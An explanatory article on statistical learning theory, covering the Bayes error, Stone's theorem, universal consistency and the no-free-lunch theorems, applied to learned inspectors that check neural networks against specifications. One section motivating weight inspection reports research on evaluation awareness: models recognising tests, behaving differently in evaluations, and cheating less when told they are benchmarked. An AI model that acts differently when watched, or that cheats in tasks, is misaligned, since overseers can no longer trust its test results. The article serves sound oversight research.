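# Universal consistency, the no-free-lunch theorem, and learned models that check neural networks against a specification

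## What does it mean for a learned model to judge a network against a specification?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and nobody can read them, as one might read ordinary source code, to find out whether the network does what its developers want. One proposed remedy is to train a second model, here called an *inspector*, to check the network against a *specification*, which is a stated condition such as never approving a payment above some limit. The inspector takes in the network's weights, its activations (the intermediate values that arise while it runs), or both, and outputs either "matches" or "does not match".

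To find out whether an inspector could be reliable for every network it might be given, we have to build inspectors and test them. Part of the answer also comes from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a procedure can predict new cases from old ones with known answers. Some of its theorems apply to every possible prediction problem, so they bear directly on whether an all-purpose inspector is possible.

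### A network small enough to count

Once its weights are fixed, a network is a mathematical function, and different weights generally give a different function. A toy case makes this concrete. Let the input $x$ be a whole number from 0 to 255. The network has three hidden units, which compute

$$h_i = \max(0,\; w_i x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3,$$

and it outputs 1 if $v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + v_3h_3 + c > 0$, and 0 otherwise. Ten numbers determine everything it does: three $w$'s, three $b$'s, three $v$'s and $c$. Call all ten of them weights, and give each 8 bits, so that it takes one of 256 values, the whole numbers from −128 to 127. There are then $256^{10} = 2^{80}$ possible networks, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. The specification is that the network never outputs 1 on an input above 200.

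Checking one of these networks is easy, because only 55 inputs lie above 200 and a computer can run them all. Checking every network would take about 38 million years, even at a billion networks a second. So we can compute the correct verdict for any given network but not for all of them, and an inspector that learns from examples has to judge nearly all networks by generalising.

A very small change to the weights can also flip the label. A network with $w_1 = 1$, $b_1 = -128$, $v_1 = 1$, $c = -126$ and the other six weights at zero outputs 1 when $\max(0, x - 128) - 126$ exceeds zero. This happens only at $x = 255$, and that single input makes the network violate the specification. Lowering $c$ by one step, to −127, makes the network output 0 everywhere, so it satisfies the specification. The two networks differ by the smallest possible change to one weight and agree on 255 of 256 inputs,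 but they have opposite labels. Some large changes to the weights, on the other hand, leave the function unchanged. For example, reordering the three hidden units can give up to six different lists of weights that all compute the same function. A good inspector has to give opposite labels to the two networks that differ only in $c$, and the same label to every reordering of a network.

### Behavioural and mechanistic specifications

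The condition on inputs above 200 is a *behavioural* specification because it concerns only which outputs go with which inputs. A *mechanistic* specification, such as "computes addition by carrying digits", concerns how the network arrives at its outputs. Two networks could both add any pair of numbers from 0 to 99, one by adding the units, passing a carry to the tens and then adding the tens, and the other by having in effect memorised a table of all 10,000 sums. Their outputs are identical, so no behavioural specification can separate them, but only the network that carries digits meets the mechanistic one. The difference can matter in practice because a procedure for carrying might extend to longer numbers, unlike a memorised table.

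The toy case allows mechanistic specifications too. One example is that no hidden unit is active (has a value above zero) on inputs above 200. The network with all ten weights at zero and the network above with $c = -127$ both output 0 on every input, but only the all-zero network satisfies this specification. The other network's first hidden unit is active on every input from 129 upward.

Testing can establish whether a network meets a behavioural specification if there are few enough relevant inputs to run them all. For a mechanistic specification, even a complete record of inputs and outputs may not be enough, and someone first has to define "carrying" in terms of weights and activations.

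### Why anyone wants a judge that looks inside

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists audits before deployment, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents among the kinds of oversight on which safety increasingly depends. Behavioural tests are an obvious way to audit a model before deployment, but they have two weaknesses that make an inspector attractive.

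Testing can cover only a tiny share of a language model's possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 fragments each. Testing can miss rare failures even when there are few possible inputs. Someone who tests the network with $c = -126$ on 20 of the 55 relevant inputs, picked at random, will miss its one bad input about 64% of the time.

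The other weakness is that recent models often suspect they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that oversight relies on are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model can consider this without acting on it, but in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit of the model, readings of its internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier Anthropic models.

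How much this distorts test results is less clear, and it does not always make the model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations, which is not what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which adding one line, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The same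 line reduced its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Together, the two studies suggest that a tester can't assume the effect is absent and can't easily predict its direction.

Reading weights avoids this problem because a network that isn't running can't respond to the test. Reading activations avoids it only partly, because someone has to run the network on chosen inputs to produce them. The choice of inputs therefore matters again, and what the network can infer from those inputs matters too.

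### Classifiers and the Bayes error

To ask what such an inspector could achieve in principle, it helps to borrow the standard vocabulary of classification, set out by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*. An observation $x$ is a list of numbers, and it comes with a label $y$, which is 0 or 1. A *classifier* $g$ is any function that assigns a label to each observation. Observations and labels occur together at random, as a pair $(X, Y)$, and the *distribution* of the pair describes how often each combination turns up. The error probability of the classifier is the chance that it gets a random case wrong:

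$$L(g) = \mathbf{P}\{g(X) \neq Y\}.$$

Suppose for a moment that the distribution is known. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the label is 1 given the observation $x$. The best one can do is to answer 1 when $\eta(x)$ is above one half and 0 otherwise. That answer is wrong with probability $\min(\eta(x), 1 - \eta(x))$, and averaging over all observations gives the lowest error probability that any classifier can reach on this distribution, the *Bayes error*:

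$$L^* = \mathbf{E}\{\min(\eta(X),\, 1 - \eta(X))\}.$$

Devroye and colleagues illustrate the Bayes error with a made-up student who passes a course exactly when $T + B + E < 7$, where $T$ measures time spent watching television, $B$ counts daily beers, and $E$ stands for other obstacles such as laziness. The three quantities are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. An observer who knows all three can predict the result perfectly, so the Bayes error is zero. It rises to about 0.020 if $E$ is hidden, about 0.022 if only $T$ is known, and about 0.030 if nothing is known. The student is the same in every case, so the increase comes entirely from what the observer doesn't know. No classifier using the same observations can have a lower error than the Bayes error, however much data it is trained on.

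In practice, the learner does not know the distribution and has only $n$ labelled examples. A *classification rule* is a procedure that turns $n$ such examples into a classifier, for every $n$. The usual assumption is that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. Devroye and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption indeed", but they make it throughout their book because there is no hope of finding a good classifier without some assurance that the examples are representative.

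### Inspection as classification

Inspection fits this scheme with little change. The observation $X$ is now a whole network, written as a list of its weights, which has ten numbers in the toy case and billions for a large language model. The label $Y$ is 1 for "matches" and 0 for "does not match". The inspector is the classifier, and the distribution is the *population of networks*, which gives the probability that each network turns up for inspection. Researchers already train models in this way to predict other properties of networks, and how well these models do depends heavily on the population. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a simple linear classifier had to tell from a network's weights which image classes the network had learned. The classifier scored 0.844 when all the networks descended from one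 ancestor, and 0.502, near chance, when each had started from its own random weights.

If the specification is precise and the inspector has all the weights, the weights determine the label. Then $\eta(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and the Bayes error is zero for every population. The Bayes error can be positive when the inspector sees only part of the network. Suppose that half the networks in a toy population are the one with $c = -126$, half are the one with $c = -127$, and the inspector has every weight except $c$. The Bayes error is then one half, so the best inspector does no better than a coin flip. More generally, transforming an observation can never lower its Bayes error, a fact that Devroye and colleagues set as an exercise. An inspector that works from a summary of the network, such as a single layer or the activations on a few inputs, may therefore have a higher Bayes error than one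 that has all the weights.

A single error probability also hides a distinction that matters a lot here. A *false pass* is a verdict of "matches" on a network that violates the specification. A *false alarm* is a verdict of "does not match" on a network that satisfies it. The overall error combines the two in proportion to how common each kind of network is:

$$L(g) = \mathbf{P}\{Y = 0\}\,\mathbf{P}\{g(X) = 1 \mid Y = 0\} + \mathbf{P}\{Y = 1\}\,\mathbf{P}\{g(X) = 0 \mid Y = 1\}.$$

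If one network in a thousand violates the specification, an inspector that passes every network has an error probability of only 0.001 but catches no violations. For a safety audit, the false-pass rate, which is the first conditional probability in the formula, usually matters most.

When violating and satisfying networks can look alike to the inspector, lowering either the false-pass rate or the false-alarm rate tends to raise the other. Let $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ describe how often the observation $x$ occurs among satisfying and among violating networks, and let the inspector answer "matches" when $t f_1(x) > f_0(x)$ for some threshold $t$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no inspector with an equal or lower false-pass rate can have a lower false-alarm rate. A smaller $t$ makes the inspector stricter, so it gives fewer false passes and more false alarms. If the full weights are available and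 the specification is precise, the two groups do not overlap, so the Bayes error is zero and the ideal inspector faces no such trade-off. An inspector trained on $n$ examples can still be far from perfect and may make both kinds of mistake, because its examples cover only a small part of the population.

In the toy case, a single inspector that works on all $2^{80}$ networks exists. It runs the 55 inputs and reports whether the output was ever 1. Any impossibility result must therefore concern what a procedure can *learn* from a limited number of labelled networks. The claim to test is that a theorem forbids any single learned inspector from working on all networks. This claim is false if it means that no classification rule is universally consistent. A rule is universally consistent if, for every distribution, its error tends to the Bayes error as examples accumulate, and Stone proved in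 1977 that such rules exist. The so-called no-free-lunch theorems instead rule out a guarantee that, at some fixed sample size, the error will be close to the Bayes error whatever the distribution.

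## Does a universally consistent classifier exist?

Yes, and one of the oldest learning methods is an example. It gives a new case the most common label among the most similar labelled cases. Stone proved that this method is universally consistent if the number of similar cases it uses grows at a suitable rate as examples accumulate. Some neural-network learners are also universally consistent. A universally consistent inspector therefore exists too, but the guarantee is so weak that a procedure that only memorises networks can meet it.

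### Weak, strong and universal consistency

Write $D_n$ for the $n$ labelled examples and $g_n$ for the classifier that a rule builds from them. A different draw of examples would give a different classifier, so the error probability is itself random:

$$L_n = \mathbf{P}\{g_n(X) \neq Y \mid D_n\}.$$

Here the examples stay fixed and only the new case $(X, Y)$ is random. The rule is *weakly consistent* for a given distribution if the average of $L_n$ over all draws of examples tends to the Bayes error:

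$$\mathbf{E}L_n \to L^* \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

Since $L_n$ can never fall below $L^*$, this means that a large set of examples will very probably give a nearly optimal classifier. The rule is *strongly consistent* if

$$\mathbf{P}\{\lim_{n \to \infty} L_n = L^*\} = 1,$$

so that the error settles at the Bayes error along practically every endless stream of examples. Strong consistency implies weak consistency. A rule is *universally* consistent, weakly or strongly, if the property holds for every distribution of $(X, Y)$.

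We fix the distribution before letting $n$ grow, so a universally consistent rule may need a hundred examples for one distribution and $10^{30}$ for another.

"Every distribution" includes some very odd ones. In an example from Devroye and colleagues, $X$ is half the time a number drawn evenly from the interval between 0 and 1, and half the time a fraction from a list $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ of all fractions in that interval, where $r_i$ comes up with probability $2^{-i}$. The label is 1 for fractions and 0 for all other numbers. The rule that copies the label of the single closest example is consistent for this distribution, even though fractions lie arbitrarily close to every point. A few fractions carry most of the list's probability, so they soon appear among the examples, and a new case equal to one of them has an exact match. Examples with label 0 fill the gaps between those fractions more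 and more densely, so for nearly every other number the closest example has label 0.

### Stone's theorem

Stone's theorem concerns rules that estimate $\eta(x)$, the probability of label 1 given the observation $x$, by a weighted average of the labels in the examples:

$$\eta_n(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ni}(x)\, Y_i.$$

The voting weights $W_{ni}(x)$, which have nothing to do with the weights of a network, are never negative and add up to one. They depend on $x$ and on the observations $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, but not on the labels. The classifier answers 1 if $\eta_n(x)$ exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. Such a rule is universally consistent if three conditions hold for every distribution of $X$:

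1. There is a constant $c$ such that $\mathbf{E}\{\sum_i W_{ni}(X) f(X_i)\} \leq c\,\mathbf{E}f(X)$ for every non-negative function $f$ with a finite average.
2. For every distance $a > 0$, the expected total weight of examples farther than $a$ from $X$ tends to zero.
3. The expected value of the largest single weight, $\mathbf{E}\{\max_i W_{ni}(X)\}$, tends to zero.

To see what the conditions do, it helps to start from a bound that Devroye and colleagues use in their proof:

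$$\mathbf{E}L_n - L^* \leq 2\sqrt{\mathbf{E}\{(\eta_n(X) - \eta(X))^2\}}.$$

It is therefore enough for the estimate $\eta_n$ to approach $\eta$ on average. One source of error is noise in the labels, since the same observation may come with label 1 on one occasion and 0 on another. Condition 3 makes this noise average out, because each example's share of the vote shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

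The estimate can also go wrong because the voters differ from the new case. Condition 2 ensures that the votes come from closer and closer examples, which is enough if $\eta$ is continuous. But $\eta$ may be discontinuous everywhere, as it is with the fractions. The proof therefore replaces $\eta$ with a continuous function that differs little from it on average at new cases. By Condition 1, the average difference at the voters is at most $c$ times as large, so it is small too.

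### Nearest neighbours

The *$k$-nearest-neighbour rule* gives weight $1/k$ to each of the $k$ examples closest to the new case and zero to the rest. Condition 3 holds if $k$ grows without bound, because the largest weight is $1/k$. Condition 2 holds if $k/n$ tends to zero. Any small ball around the new case with probability $q > 0$ will contain about $qn$ of the $n$ examples, which eventually exceeds $k$, so the $k$ nearest all lie inside the ball. Setting $k$ to about $\sqrt{n}$ satisfies both conditions, giving $k = 100$ for 10,000 examples and $k = 1{,}000$ for a million.

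Condition 1 takes some geometry. It could fail if a single point were among the $k$ nearest neighbours of too many others and so influenced too many votes. Stone divided the space around a point into cones narrow enough that any two directions in the same cone differ by at most 60 degrees. If two examples lie in one cone, the farther one is closer to its companion than to the central point. So only the $k$ closest examples in each cone can have the central point among their own $k$ nearest neighbours. If $\gamma_d$ cones cover a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $k\gamma_d$ examples can do so, and condition 1 holds with $c = \gamma_d$. Six cones are enough in the plane. In general, Devroye and colleagues give the bound

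$$\gamma_d \leq \left(1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 - \sqrt{3}}}\right)^d - 1,$$

which is roughly $4.86^d$, or about 7 million for the ten weights of the toy network. The theorem requires only that the constant be finite, so its size does not affect consistency.

With $k = 1$ the single neighbour has all the weight, however many examples there are, and condition 3 fails. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.9 for every observation. The best classifier always answers 1 and has an error of 0.1. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule copies its neighbour's label, so it errs whenever that label differs from the true one, which has probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. Three neighbours bring the error down to about 0.122, but no fixed number brings it to 0.1. For any distribution, the limiting error of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule lies between $L^*$ and $2L^*(1 - L^*)$. If the Bayes error is zero,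 the limit is zero as well. The same holds for any fixed odd $k$, as Cesa-Bianchi (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms*.

Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (1994) showed in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* that weak and strong consistency are equivalent for nearest-neighbour estimates of a bounded quantity, such as a label of 0 or 1.

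A method can be flexible enough to represent any classifier and still not be consistent. Cesa-Bianchi's example is a decision tree grown by repeatedly making the split of the observation space that lowers the error most. Nearly all the probability lies in a square with a two-by-two chequerboard of labels, and a small share $\varepsilon$ lies in a second square with infinitely many stripes. No single split of the chequerboard lowers the error, but separating another stripe always does, so the procedure only ever splits the stripes. Its error never falls below $(1 - \varepsilon)/2$, although the Bayes error is zero.

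### Which neural networks are universally consistent?

The inspectors that people build are usually neural networks rather than nearest-neighbour rules. In *Strong Universal Consistency of Neural-Network Classifiers*, Faragó and Lugosi (1993) proved strong universal consistency for networks with one hidden layer. Their rule chooses, among all networks with $m$ hidden units, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the $n$ examples. The number $m$ must grow without bound, so that some network of that size comes close to the best possible classifier. It must also grow slowly enough that $m \log n / n$ tends to zero, so that a network with few mistakes on the examples also makes few on new cases. Using about $\sqrt{n}$ hidden units meets both conditions. However, their method for finding the best network takes time exponential in the product of $m$ and the number of inputs.

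Much of the later work concerns regression, in which the learner estimates a number rather than a label. These results carry over to classification because, by the bound above, comparing a universally consistent estimate of $\eta$ with one half gives a universally consistent classifier. *Universal Consistency of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) proved universal consistency for deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole input. The theorem covers observations from a closed and bounded region.

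Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples, and engineers train them by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (2022), Drews and Kohler proved universal consistency for a learner with both features. It runs a huge number of small networks in parallel and adds up their outputs. The inner weights start at random values and barely change, so training mostly determines how much each small network contributes. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing" rather than representation learning. Their training objective included an extra penalty on large weights, which *Analysis of the expected $L_2$ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) removed for bounded observations.

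We can conclude little from these theorems about networks of realistic size. In Drews and Kohler's theorem, the number of parallel networks must grow faster than $n^{2d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of inputs. For ten inputs and a thousand examples, $n^{2d}$ is $10^{60}$.

*Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) covers more familiar networks, whose units have the same $\max(0, \cdot)$ form as in the toy case. Its theorem gives strong universal consistency if the width or the depth is at least $n$ and training finds the weights that minimise a standard measure of error. The theorem does not show that gradient descent would find those weights. Ko and Huo remark that their proof needs the trained network to classify every training example correctly. No classifier can do that if the same observation appears with both labels,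 so the proof does not seem to cover distributions where this happens. This gap does not affect an inspector that has the full weights, a precise specification and correctly labelled examples, because the same network then always has the same label.

### Where the guarantee fails

Stone's cones rely on Euclidean space having finitely many dimensions. In Hilbert space, its counterpart with infinitely many coordinates, the nearest-neighbour rule is no longer universally consistent. Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020), in *Universal Consistency of the k-NN Rule in Metric Spaces and Nagata Dimension*, adapted a counterexample that David Preiss had devised for another purpose. Its points are paths through a tree whose nodes split into more and more branches at each level. Endless paths have label 1 and finite paths have label 0, and each endless path lies close to the finite paths that form its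 beginning. The branching is so rapid that a small ball around an endless path contains far more probability from finite paths than from endless ones, and the imbalance grows as the ball shrinks. The neighbours of an endless path therefore tend to have label 0, so the rule tends to misclassify it.

Pestov (2026), in the third part of *Universal Consistency of the k-NN Rule in Metric Spaces and Nagata Dimension*, completed a description of the metric spaces (sets of points with a distance between every two of them) in which the nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent. Among spaces that are *separable*, meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and *complete*, meaning that no limit points are missing, they are exactly those that satisfy a geometric condition due to Jun-Iti Nagata. This condition takes the place of Stone's cones. The choice of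 distance matters even on the ordinary number line. Pestov shows that the rule fails there under some distance for which the same sequences converge as under the usual one.

Other rules still succeed in these spaces. Every complete separable space with uncountably many points can be matched one-to-one with the numbers from 0 to 1 so that every event keeps its probability. A rule can convert each observation into its number and take a majority vote among the labels of the nearest numbers. Because the conversion leaves the Bayes error unchanged, Stone's theorem shows that this rule is consistent, even though the matching may destroy every useful similarity between observations.

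The existence of a universally consistent rule is in doubt only for much stranger spaces. One such space is the real numbers with the distance between any two different numbers set to 1. This space is not separable, and all examples are equally far from a new case, except any that coincide with it. Hanneke, Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss call a space *essentially separable* if every distribution on it gives probability one to some separable part. They proved that universally consistent rules exist in exactly these spaces. Whether any other spaces exist depends on large cardinals, infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist.

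A more practical limit is the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. If every new case fell in a region with no earlier cases, and the labels there could be anything, the earlier labels would be no help. *Universal Online Learning* (2022) shows how far one can relax the assumption when the label is a fixed function of the observation. A modified 1-nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent for a broad class of dependent sequences, roughly those in which new cases mostly fall in regions that already contain earlier ones. The rule is also *optimistically universal*, meaning it succeeds on every sequence for which universal consistency is possible. An inspector might therefore cope with networks that developers derive from one another, but not if new kinds of network kept appearing indefinitely.

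### A universally consistent inspector

All networks of one architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) have the same number of weights, so they are points in a Euclidean space of that many dimensions, not in one of the exotic spaces. The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule is therefore a universally consistent inspector for that architecture. A single neighbour is enough when the Bayes error is zero, which it is when the inspector is given all the weights and the specification is precise.

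Networks with different architectures have weight lists of different lengths. But a finite text can describe any finite architecture, so we can number the architectures 1, 2, 3 and so on. Together their networks form a countable union of Euclidean spaces. An inspector can sort its examples by architecture and compare a new network only with examples of the same architecture. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a network from the population has architecture $j$, and let $e_j(n)$ be the inspector's expected excess over the Bayes error on that architecture. Then

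$$\mathbf{E}L_n - L^* = \sum_{j} p_j\, e_j(n).$$

Every architecture with positive probability eventually supplies as many examples as we like, so each $e_j(n)$ tends to zero. Finitely many architectures make up, say, 99.9% of the population, so their part of the sum tends to zero, and the others add at most 0.001. The same argument works for any percentage below 100, so the whole sum tends to zero. A single inspector is therefore universally consistent for networks of every finite architecture.

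### Memorising networks

A much cruder inspector has the same guarantee if weights have finite precision, as they do on any computer. Each architecture then has finitely many possible networks, and all architectures together have countably many. The inspector stores every labelled example. When a new network is identical to a stored one, it returns the stored label, and otherwise it always answers "does not match". It can be wrong only about networks that are missing from its examples. If network $i$ has probability $p_i$ in the population, the chance that a new network is missing is

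$$\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^n.$$

This tends to zero for every population, by the same reasoning as for the architectures, so plain memorisation is universally consistent. If the labels were noisy, the inspector could instead return the most common label among identical examples.

In the toy case, memorisation needs an impractically large number of examples. If all $2^{80}$ networks are equally likely, then after a billion examples the inspector recognises fewer than one new network in $10^{15}$. Recognising half of them takes about $8 \times 10^{23}$ examples, or about 27 million years of collecting a billion labelled networks a second. Recognising 99% would take about 180 million years. Treating reorderings of the three hidden units as the same network divides these times by about six. Until then, the inspector never gives a false pass if its examples are labelled correctly, but it raises a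 false alarm on practically every network that satisfies the specification.

The same inspector would do well on a population of only 1,000 networks, all equally likely to appear, because after 5,000 examples the chance that the next network is new is less than 1%. Universal consistency holds in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. It also does not guarantee that every additional example helps. In one of Devroye and colleagues' examples, the Bayes error is zero, but the error of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule can rise from 0.18 with one example to about 0.19 with two.

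Comparing a new network with similar rather than identical ones may need far fewer examples, but universal consistency does not guarantee this either. With a billion examples spread evenly over the toy networks, the closest example to a new network is typically about 30 steps away in weight space, but in the earlier example a single step in $c$ reversed the correct verdict. Nearest-neighbour voting could still be right about most networks if most of them have the same label as the networks around them, which depends on the specification and the population of networks.

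## What does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out?

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learning method that is guaranteed, on every distribution, to perform well from a fixed number of examples or to approach good performance at a known rate. It does not rule out universal consistency. The name covers several results, and what each one rules out depends on the order in which the method, the sample size and the distribution are fixed.

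### A hard distribution for every sample size

The most direct version is Theorem 7.1 in the book by Devroye and colleagues. For any classification rule, any number of examples $n$ and any small $\epsilon > 0$, there is a distribution with a Bayes error of zero on which the rule's average error is at least $1/2 - \epsilon$. The rule does hardly better than a coin flip on this distribution, even though a perfect classifier exists for it.

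To prove this, let $X$ be one of $K$ points, each with probability $1/K$. A fair coin toss determines each point's label, which then stays fixed. A classifier that assigns every point its fixed label makes no mistakes, so the Bayes error is zero for each of the $2^K$ possible lists of labels. The rule is given only $n$ random points with their labels, and is then used to label a new random point.

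1. The new point differs from any one example with probability $1 - 1/K$, so it differs from all $n$ of them with probability $(1 - 1/K)^n$.
2. If it differs from all of them, its coin toss is independent of everything the rule has seen. Whatever the rule answers, it is wrong with probability one half.
3. If the new point matches an example, the rule may well be right, so count no errors in this case. Averaged over the coin tosses and the examples, the error is then at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/K)^n$.
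4. An average cannot exceed its largest term. At least one list of labels therefore gives an error this large:

$$\max_{\text{lists}}\ \mathbf{E}L_n \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n.$$

As $K$ grows with $n$ fixed, the bound tends to one half, which proves the theorem. The proof uses the coin tosses only to find a bad list. The theorem does not assume that real-world labels are random.

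Suppose there are $n = 1$ million examples and $K = 100$ million points. The examples cover at most 1% of the points. A new point is missing from the examples with probability $(1 - 1/K)^n$, which is about 0.990, so the error on the worst list is at least about 0.495. With a billion examples, that probability falls to about 0.00005, and a rule that memorises its examples would almost never err. But someone who knew that the rule would get a billion examples could choose a much larger $K$.

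The hard distributions can have structure, such as convexity or smoothness. In an exercise, Devroye and colleagues ask the reader to prove the theorem for points in the plane when the points with label 1 form a convex region, one without dents or holes. Convexity does not help because, for any subset of $K$ points on a circle, the smallest convex region that contains the subset contains none of the other points. Convex regions can therefore produce every possible list of labels for the $K$ points, and the earlier proof still works. Much the same is true if $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is infinitely smooth, because a smooth function can still move between 0 and 1 as often as we like.

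### No guaranteed speed

Theorem 7.1 leaves a weaker hope open. Perhaps some rule exceeds the Bayes error by at most $c/n$ on every distribution, where the constant $c$ may depend on the distribution. Theorem 7.2 rules this out as well. Let $a_1 \geq a_2 \geq \ldots$ be any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, with $a_1 \leq 1/16$. For every classification rule there is then a single distribution, with a Bayes error of zero, such that

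$$\mathbf{E}L_n \geq a_n \quad \text{for every } n.$$

The sequence can fall as slowly as we like. For example, $a_n = 1/(16 + \log_{10} n)$ starts at 1/16 and reaches 0.01 only at $n = 10^{84}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Every rule therefore has some distribution on which its error stays at 1% or more up to that sample size. The hoped-for bound $c/n$ fails on the same distribution, because it eventually falls below $a_n$ for every $c$.

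The proof again uses random labels, but now on infinitely many points $1, 2, 3, \ldots$ with decreasing probabilities. The probabilities shrink so slowly that, for every $n$, the points after the $n$-th have a total probability of at least $8a_n$. After $n$ examples the rule has seen at most $n$ different points, so the unseen points also have a total probability of at least $8a_n$. The rule mislabels about half of this on average, or $4a_n$. Devroye and colleagues also choose the probabilities so that no single point after the $n$-th has much of the remaining probability, which keeps the actual error close to its average. The chance that the error is below $2a_n$ at a given $n$ is then at most $e^{-2n}$, and these bounds add up to about 0.16 over all $n$. The error is therefore at least $2a_n$ at every $n$ with probability at least 0.84. This probability is an average over the random labels,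 so some fixed list of labels has at least the same probability. For that list, the expected error at every $n$ is at least $0.84 \times 2a_n$, which exceeds $a_n$.

Neither theorem contradicts Stone's theorem that universally consistent rules exist. In Theorem 7.1, the bad distribution can depend on $n$. In Theorem 7.2, the distribution is the same for every $n$, but the lower bound $a_n$ tends to zero, so the error can tend to zero too. A contradiction would need a single distribution on which the error of a universally consistent rule stayed above some fixed positive number as $n$ grew.

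Devroye and colleagues comment on Theorem 7.2 that "universally good classification rules do not exist". They mean that no rule has a guaranteed speed of convergence on every distribution. Out of context, the comment can easily be misread as denying universal consistency, which the same book proves possible.

There is also no best rule, which is another exercise in the book. For any rule, let $b$ be the bad list of labels from Theorem 7.2. Build a second rule that answers according to $b$ until an example contradicts it, then switches to $k$-nearest-neighbour voting with a suitable $k$. The second rule never errs on the bad distribution, so it beats the first at every sample size. It is also universally consistent. If $b$ is wrong with positive probability, a contradicting example eventually turns up and the rule switches to voting. Otherwise, its error probability is already zero.

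### Averaging over all labellings

Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert took a different approach in the 1990s. Instead of looking for a bad distribution, they averaged a rule's performance over all possible ways of labelling the observations. They also counted errors only on observations that are missing from the examples, which Wolpert calls the *off-training-set* error. Suppose there are $K$ possible observations, with any distribution over them, and fewer than $K$ examples. Write $L_n^{\text{off}}(f)$ for the rule's off-training-set error when $f$ is the true labelling. Then every rule has the same average:

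$$\frac{1}{2^K} \sum_{f} \mathbf{E}L_n^{\text{off}}(f) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible labellings of those two. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one labelling, wrong about both in another, and right about only one kind in the remaining two, so its average error is one half. This holds whether the prediction extends a pattern in the six known labels or deliberately reverses it.

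The same holds for methods of choosing between learning methods. Scientists often use *cross-validation*, which withholds some of the examples from several learning methods and keeps the method that predicts them best. *Anti-cross-validation* keeps the one that predicts them worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who choose from the same set of learning methods, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's procedure turns examples into predictions, so it is itself a learning method. Their average off-training-set errors are therefore equal.

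Step 2 in the proof of Theorem 7.1 contains this averaging result. The proof then multiplies one half by the chance that a new point is unseen, and picks out one bad list. The averaging result is compatible with universal consistency. An inspector that memorises the examples has an off-training-set error of one half on average, however many examples there are, but its total error still tends to zero because unseen networks become rare.

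With many features, however, nearly every new case is unseen at realistic sample sizes, so the two kinds of error are nearly equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the difference in expected error below about one in a million for observations with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and at most a million examples.

### Which classes of classifiers can be learned?

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a result closely related to Theorem 7.1 in *Understanding Machine Learning*. If $n$ is less than half the number of possible observations, then for every rule there is a distribution on which a perfect classifier exists but the rule's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Their proof uses $2n$ equally likely points. At least half of these points are missing from the examples, and the rule mislabels half of the missing ones when averaged over all labellings,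 so for some labelling its average error is at least 1/4. An error that averages at least 1/4 and never exceeds 1 must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. With $kn$ points instead of $2n$, the average error rises to $1/2 - 1/(2k)$, which for $k = 100$ is again 0.495. Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked version of the proof in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

Another learner succeeds on the same distribution, for instance one that always outputs the correct labelling. The rule fails only because it uses no prior knowledge about which labellings to expect. Learners can avoid such failures by using this knowledge, which can be expressed as a restricted class $H$ of classifiers.

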